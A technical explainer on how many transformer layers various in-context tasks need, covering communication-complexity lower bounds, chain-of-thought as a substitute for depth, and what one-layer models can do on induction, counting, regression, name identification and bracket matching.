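Unlike $k$-hop, the task prevents the model from preparing later jumps in advance. In a variation on the Nobel Prize question, for example, the text first lists the winners for every field and year, then the birth years of many singers, then names one singer, and only at the end names a field. If the field were always physics, two layers would be enough. In the first layer, each birth-year entry could look up that year's physics winner while the last token retrieves the singer's name. In the second layer, the last token could read the winner from that singer's entry.

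If the field comes last, the birth-year entries can't attend to it, so they can't select which prize to look up. They would have to store the winner for every field, and the theorem uses so many possible queries that a small model has no room for this. The last token therefore has to find the singer, the birth year and the winner one after another, which takes three layers. An encoder's positions can also attend to later ones, so it can pass the field to every entry at the start and then use the doubling trick, which needs only a number of layers proportional to $\log L$.

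The proof extends the argument with Alice and Bob to $L + 2$ players, who each hold one part of the text and exchange messages once per layer. Because of the causal mask, players early in the text don't retain anything from the questions later players ask them. At each layer, Chen and colleagues find a large set of tables that would all produce the same messages. After $L$ layers, the last player still cannot tell some of these tables apart, although they require different answers.

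The bound applies only to extremely long texts. For a model with two layers, 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head and 16 bits of precision, $Hdp$ is 12,288, so the text must have more than about $10^{1046}$ tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise treats the theorem as an explanation of why depth matters, not as a prediction for real context lengths. The theorem shows that no fixed number of small layers can handle every such chain, but it doesn't show where a practical model will fail.

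Several papers from 2026 build on this result:

- *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts the proof to models that combine ordinary attention with cheaper linear attention. A small model with $L - 1$ ordinary layers still can't compose $L$ functions, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each of them.
- Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, generalise the task to one that very shallow quantum circuits can do but transformers of constant depth can do only if their width grows as a power of the input length.

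For state-space models, which also have a fixed-size memory, *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a much stronger bound with a different method. To compose $L + 3$ functions, each with a table of size $N$, an $L$-layer model needs $d^2 p$ to grow at least as fast as $N/L^3$, even if it may be wrong a third of the time. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, nobody has yet proved a bound for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision.

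### Writing a token instead of adding a layer

All these bounds assume that the model answers in a single pass. Like the one-layer theorem, they no longer apply if the model can write intermediate tokens before its answer (a form of chain of thought), because it can then use the result of one lookup as the query for the next.

A one-layer model can use it to solve A B C D A. The following construction doesn't show that training would find these weights. The vocabulary includes a token for every position, and the position encoding lets a head ignore its own position.

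1. On the first pass, the head at position 5 looks for another A and attends to position 1. It copies the position code from there, and the model writes the token "1".
2. On the second pass, this new token at position 6 is the destination. The head computes its query from the number 1 and attends one place further on, to position 2.
3. It copies the token at position 2, and the model outputs B.

The head copies both the token and the position each time, so an MLP after it has to select the position if the current token is a letter and the letter if the current token is a number.

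For the second pass, the query for a written number $m$ can be $(2(m+1), -1)$ and the key at position $j$ can be $(j, j^2)$. Multiplying their dot product by 10 gives the score $10\,(2(m+1)j - j^2)$, which is highest at $j = m + 1$. For $m = 1$:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | "1" |
| Score | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | −50 | −120 |

B gets more than 99.99 per cent of the attention. The scores fall with the square of the distance from the target, so the same factor of 10 works for a text of any length. Representing the numbers $j^2$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits.

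This is the pointer-arithmetic version of an induction head, except that the model stores the position in the text instead of in the residual stream.

For longer chains, the model has to store the position of each token it finds as well as the token itself. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the first hop finds the b at position 7. If the model stored only "b" and searched back from the end of the sequence, it would find the b at position 9 and output d. The correct output is c, which requires searching back from position 7.

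### How many written steps a chain needs

Chen and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer can compose $L$ functions in their task by writing out $L$ steps, and that its size then needs to grow only as a power of $\log n$. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of constant depth that writes out $T$ steps can simulate any Boolean circuit of size $T$, meaning a network of $T$ simple logical operations.

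According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, Peng and colleagues proved that a small one-layer model needs a number of steps at least proportional to $k$ to compose $k$ functions, which amounts to a chain of $k$ lookups. Barceló and colleagues (2025) showed that one-layer models of any size need exactly $k$ steps, but only under hard attention to a single position.

Sanford and colleagues proved a similar result for $k$-hop. A one-layer model needs either at least $k$ written tokens or a size $mHp$ that grows at least as fast as $N/k^6$, where $m$ is its embedding dimension. The sixth power makes the size requirement weak for texts of ordinary length. For 16 hops, $k^6$ is about 16.8 million, so the requirement is meaningful only for texts much longer than that.

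For very long texts, though, written tokens are a less efficient substitute for depth than they first appear. Following sixteen hops takes six layers, whereas a one-layer model has to write at least sixteen tokens unless it is very large. An extra layer updates every position at once, so all positions can double their jumps together. A written token adds only one position, and the model has to finish it before starting the next.

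## Which behaviours can appear in a one-layer model

The argument against one-layer induction heads also applies to other behaviours. To make a prediction, the model has to read from an earlier position, the source. If the choice of source depends only on the tokens at the two positions and on the positions themselves, one attention layer may be enough. If it also depends on any other token, such as the one before the source, a first-layer head can't make the choice. The model then needs an earlier layer to move the missing information, or a layer whose size grows with the length of the text.

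| Where the head has to attend | What determines the choice | Possible in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| All positions equally | nothing | yes |
| The first token | source position | yes |
| The previous token | both positions | yes |
| A position named by the current token | destination token, source position | yes |
| An earlier copy of the current token | both tokens | yes |
| The token after that copy | destination token, token before the source | no |

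A task that passes this test can still be hard for other reasons, and one that fails may still be possible on short texts, as the two-head solution for A B C D A shows. A result from Bhattamishra and colleagues makes the second half of the test more exact. If the tokens of a text are split between two people in any way, they can work out the output of a one-layer transformer of width $m$ with $H$ heads and $p$ bits of precision by exchanging $3m(p+\log N)H$ bits, where $N$ is the length of the text. If solving the task under some split requires exchanging more bits than that, the model is too small for the task.

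One-layer transformers can often easily learn the tasks they are able to represent. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a width of 64 to return the token at a position named at the end of the text. With 64 possible tokens and texts of up to 400 tokens, the models were nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps. Much larger recurrent models did worse on texts longer than 100 tokens.

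An attention head can find a source whose position varies if the source can be recognised by its own content. In *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024), one vector in a random sequence determines the answer, and its position changes from sequence to sequence. That vector's mean points in a fixed direction, while the other vectors have mean zero, so a head can use the direction to find it. If the preceding vector carried this mark instead, the informative vector could not be recognised by its own content.

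### Counting tokens

A head that attends equally to every position computes how often each token has occurred. In the sequence A B C D A, each position gets a weight of 1/5, so the average of the one-hot vectors has 2/5 in the entry for A and 1/5 in the entries for B, C and D. A one-layer model can use these frequencies to make tokens that are frequent in the context more likely, in addition to the skip-trigram copying found in 2021.

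Deeper models also go through a stage of predicting from token counts during training. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, mostly with two or three possible tokens. Each sequence had new transition probabilities. The models first gave all tokens the same probability, then predicted from token counts, and after a long plateau suddenly switched to counting pairs.

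The two kinds of count can lead to opposite predictions. In A B A B A B A, A makes up four of the seven tokens, so token counts favour A. But B has followed A all three times. With $k$ possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes after $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$. For B after A, this gives 4/5.

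A one-layer transformer trained on the same task showed no sudden improvement and never reached the pair solution. This fits the test, since pair counts depend on each source's predecessor. The 2024 size bound doesn't determine whether the model could have reached that solution, because the bound applies only to exact answers and the task requires approximate probabilities.

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model without softmax, in which each key is a weighted sum of the tokens at and before its position. If the key contains only the current token and attention does not depend on whether tokens match, the model counts tokens. If the key contains only the previous token and attention does depend on a match, the model counts pairs. The same shift from the current token to the previous one lets a one-layer model with altered keys do induction.

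Learning to count tokens seems to delay learning to count pairs. On training data where predicting from token counts was no better than guessing, the two-layer models learned to count pairs much faster and spent little time on the plateau.

### Linear regression and the format of the input

Researchers often study in-context learning with linear regression. Each input is a vector $x_i$, and its answer is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, sometimes with added noise. Each sequence contains several examples followed by a new input $x_q$, and the model has to predict the answer for $x_q$. Since $w$ differs between sequences, the model has to infer it from the examples.

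One layer can make a reasonable prediction if each input shares a token with its answer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) uses this format, with $(x_i, y_i)$ for each example and $(x_q, 0)$ for the question. It also replaces softmax attention with linear attention, where the weights are the dot products themselves. If the keys and queries contain the inputs and the values contain the answers, the head can output

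$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i (x_q \cdot x_i)\, y_i$$

for some constant $\eta$. This is the prediction from a single step of gradient descent. Starting from $w = 0$, one step on the squared error gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and multiplying by $x_q$ gives the same sum.

For example, suppose the input (1, 0) has the answer 2 and (0, 1) has the answer 3. The question (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each input, so with $\eta = 1$ the head outputs 2 + 3 = 5. This is exact because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. In general, a single step only approximates the answer. The paper proves that, for its random regression tasks, no single layer of linear attention can do better.

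This works because it passes the test. How much an example should count depends on $x_q$ and $x_i$, which are in the destination and source tokens, and $y_i$ is also in the source token. The order of the examples doesn't matter, so *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies one-layer softmax attention with no position encoding.

Putting inputs and answers in separate tokens changes this. Consider these two sequences, each ending in the question $x_1$:

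$$x_1,\ 2,\ x_2,\ 3,\ x_1 \qquad\qquad x_1,\ 3,\ x_2,\ 2,\ x_1$$

The correct answer is 2 for the first sequence and 3 for the second. Both sequences contain the same tokens, so a one-layer model without position information gives them the same answer, as in Derivation 1. With joint tokens, the first sequence contains $(x_1, 2)$ and the second contains $(x_1, 3)$, so the model can give them different answers.

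An extra layer solves the problem if the model has position information. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proves that one attention head can merge alternating input and answer tokens into joint tokens. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives a similar construction where a head copies each $x_i$ into the token after it. This is a previous-token head, which is also the first step in an induction circuit.

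In the 2022 paper, a two-layer model trained on alternating tokens matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. The first layer apparently merged the tokens, which left only the second for regression.

Regression is possible without a separate merging layer, though. Without noise, $d$ independent examples determine a $w$ with $d$ coordinates. A wide layer could copy the first $d$ examples to the last position using only their positions, and a large MLP could then solve for $w$.

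Lookup also depends on the token format. Suppose a text consists of the joint tokens (A, B) and (C, D), followed by (A, –). A head can use the left halves as keys and the right halves as values, so it can match A with A and copy B in one layer. It will also match (A, –) with itself, but this only weakens the output because the right half is empty. Splitting each pair into two tokens turns the task back into induction.

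Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction for nearest-neighbour prediction uses two layers to handle inputs and labels that are in separate tokens. The model has to find the earlier input most similar to the current one and return its label, which is in the next token. A head in the first layer finds that input and retrieves the position of its label, and a head in the second layer reads the label at that position. The required width and precision grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, provided the best match is clearly better than the others.

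The input format therefore matters when interpreting reports of in-context learning in one-layer models. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for example, also uses a single layer and stores the label as an extra coordinate of the input's token, so its results don't show that one layer could pair a word with the next word in ordinary text. Tokenisers occasionally combine two parts into one token in language too, so a one-layer model can use " Ralph" to complete "R" with "alph".

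### Finding the name that occurs once

A one-layer model can also solve a simplified version of a task that looks much harder, indirect object identification. In this task, the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads that solved the simplified version perfectly. Interpretability researchers had earlier found that GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, does the full task with a circuit that spans several layers.

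The simplified version has only six names and two special tokens. Each text consists of a start token, three names and a marker, and the model makes its prediction at the marker:

- John Mary Mary → John
- John Mary John → Mary

There are 60 such sequences. The models had no MLP or layer normalisation, and their residual stream had eight dimensions. The model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. The model with two heads, each half the size, reached 100 per cent accuracy.

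A one-layer model can do this task, even though it appears to fail the test. Whether the answer is the first or second name depends on the third, and a head at the marker can't use the third name to choose between the other two. But the model can get the answer by adding the outputs of two heads that each attend to fixed positions. One head attends equally to the first two names and raises the logit of each by 5. The other attends to the third name and lowers its logit by 5. The repeated name ends up at 0, the other name at 5, and the four absent names at 0.

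A single head that copies all names equally strongly can't do this. Write $w_j$ for the exponential of its score at the $j$-th name. To rank the right name higher in both examples, it would need

$$w_1(\text{John}) > w_2(\text{Mary}) + w_3(\text{Mary}), \qquad w_2(\text{Mary}) > w_1(\text{John}) + w_3(\text{John})$$

The first requires $w_1(\text{John}) > w_2(\text{Mary})$, and the second requires the opposite. A head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would rank the two names correctly but put both below the four absent names.

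Adhikari's two trained heads split the task similarly. One attends to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The other attends mostly to the third name and the unrepeated name, and outputs roughly the difference between the right and wrong answers.

The second head's attention seems to contradict the 2021 argument, because it appears to pick out the non-repeated name in the first layer. However, for any particular pair of names in the first two positions, the ratio between their weights is the same whatever the third name is. The preference can appear only in an average over different names. Suppose a head gives John nine times the weight of Mary at every position:

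| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mary John John | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On average, this head attends most to the first name, which occurs once. In the second sequence, however, it gives that name only 5 per cent of its attention. It attends more strongly to John, and when John occurs twice, the attention is split between the two copies. Adhikari also replaced all the names with their average embedding, and the second head then attended mainly to the third position. This fits the explanation that its apparent selection of the unrepeated name depends on how strongly it attends to particular names.

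The simplification removes most of the original task's difficulty. In ordinary text, sentences vary in length and the repeated name can occur anywhere, so a model can't find it by attending to a fixed position. The text may also contain other names. Adhikari included all 60 sequences in every training batch, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would generalise even to new combinations of the same names.

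The simplified task can also be described as finding the name that occurs once. Token counts are enough to do this, which may be why a version without position embeddings still reached about 70 per cent. In the induction task, however, token counts can't distinguish A B C D A from C B A D A.

### Nested brackets

Token counts are not enough to recognise correctly nested brackets. The strings ( [ ] ) and ( [ ) ] contain the same brackets, but only the first is correctly nested. To check a closing bracket, a model has to compare it with the most recent unclosed opening bracket, and which bracket that is depends on all the brackets in between.

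A one-layer model needs to grow with the text even in the simplest case, where each opening bracket has its closing bracket right after it. Let Alice choose the types of the opening brackets and Bob the types of the closing ones. The string is valid only if their two lists agree everywhere. For a string of length $N$, each list has $N/2$ bits, and comparing two such lists exactly takes at least $N/2$ bits of communication. Bhattamishra and colleagues raise this to $N-1$ bits by allowing a nesting depth of two, which gives

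$$mH \ge \frac{N-1}{3(p + \log N)}$$

This bound is too weak to explain why the one-layer models did poorly beyond about 100 brackets. Two-layer transformers with a quarter of the width were nearly perfect at up to 400.

A transformer can use a second layer to check whether the two halves of a text are identical. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' two-layer construction, each position in the second half uses the first layer's attention to retrieve the token at the matching position in the first half, and the MLP compares the two tokens. The second layer then averages over all positions to detect whether any comparison failed. A one-layer model can make the same comparison at each position, but it has no later attention layer to combine the results.

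### Following a chain of letters

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) uses a task that depends on both copying and memorised facts. Letters form chains with fixed arithmetic relations. For example, B is always A + 1, and C is always B + 2. The training texts contain short pieces of these chains, mixed with unrelated letters that have random values. In the test, the model has to write out a full chain it never saw in training, with the letters in the right order and the correct value for each.

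Before each question, the model sees a few worked examples with the same letters in the same order but different values. To find the next letter, it can look up the current letter in an earlier example and see what came next. This is close to the induction task. Yin and Wang compared four small transformers:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Letter order, training-style texts | Letter order, full chains | Whole chain correct |
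|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.768 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.138 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Only the model with two layers and two heads did the task perfectly. Parameter count doesn't explain this, since the one-layer models had 42 million parameters and the two-layer models had 48 million.

On full chains, though, one layer with two heads did as well as two layers with one head. The effect of depth is much clearer on the training-style texts, which contain random unrelated letters that a model can place only by using the examples. Full chains have no such letters, so a model could identify which letters occur in the examples and order them by the links it memorised in training, without looking up what followed each letter. This would be similar to skip-trigram copying and probably explains much of the one-layer model's 77.6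 per cent.

Yin and Wang looked for the mechanism behind the lookup in a model with three layers and three heads per layer. The model predicts the next letter from a comma, where it attends to a comma in an earlier example. All commas are the same token, so a first-layer head could tell them apart only by position. In the trained model, first-layer heads write the nearby letters into each comma's vector, and a second-layer head uses these letters to find the right comma. Both the query and the key therefore depend on the first layer, whereas in a standard induction head only the key does.

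The values fit the test less well. To work out B, the model has to find the number that belongs to A, and a first-layer head can't detect which letter a number follows. Yet even the one-layer models gave the right value at least 97 per cent of the time, so a model can do very well on a particular dataset without the lookup that seems necessary. Yin and Wang used three-layer models to probe how a model finds this number, so their probes don't explain how one-layer models get the value right.

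### Consequences for interpretability

Small models are useful because researchers can inspect every part of them, but a one-layer model can't substitute for a circuit that relies on composition. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large language models may be overly complex because training requires those models to do many tasks at once. His experiment doesn't test this, because the two-head model never has to search for the repeated name. Its simplicity is therefore weak evidence that the extra steps in GPT-2 small are unnecessary. Training small models on texts in which the names' positions vary would allow a fairer comparison.

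Different mechanisms can also produce similar attention patterns. Adhikari trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on the same task. At the marker, its second-layer head attended to almost the same places as the second head of the one-layer model. But accuracy fell by about 100 per cent when he removed the first layer's output from the second-layer head's queries, by 93 per cent when he removed it from the values, and by 27 per cent when he removed it from the keys. The abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys, but in these results accuracy depended more on queries and values.

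The first layer's attention suggests why the values matter. At the third name, the first-layer head appears to attend more to whichever earlier name is different, which is possible because the third name is now the destination. The second head can then read the answer from the third name's position, although its attention pattern shows only that it attended to the repeated name. Relatedly, Edelman and colleagues point out that during training, a second-layer head can attend to very different places if the first layer changes, even when its own weights stay nearly the same.

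Good performance on repeated text doesn't show which mechanism a model uses either. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) argues that language models have more than one way to copy, just as a person can copy a passage character by character or use their knowledge of the language to copy larger pieces. Matching single tokens also can't easily explain translation, where four French tokens may correspond to two English ones.

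Even a head that passes the standard test on random tokens may do something else in ordinary text. *some common confusion about induction heads* lists four heads in GPT-2 small that are in the top 10 per cent for both prefix matching and copying. In the circuit for indirect object identification, two of them help detect the repeated name and the other two copy the answer. The test can also miss heads. In a reply to a comment on the post, its author reports heads in the same model that depend strongly on distant text but score low as induction heads.

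Large language models have dozens of layers, which is deep enough for induction, so the one-layer limit affects only where in the model a behaviour can begin. An ordinary induction head can appear in the second layer at the earliest, and the four in GPT-2 small are in the sixth, seventh and tenth layers. If a first-layer head scores highly on repeated random tokens, changing the length of the repeated block would show whether it merely attends a fixed distance back.
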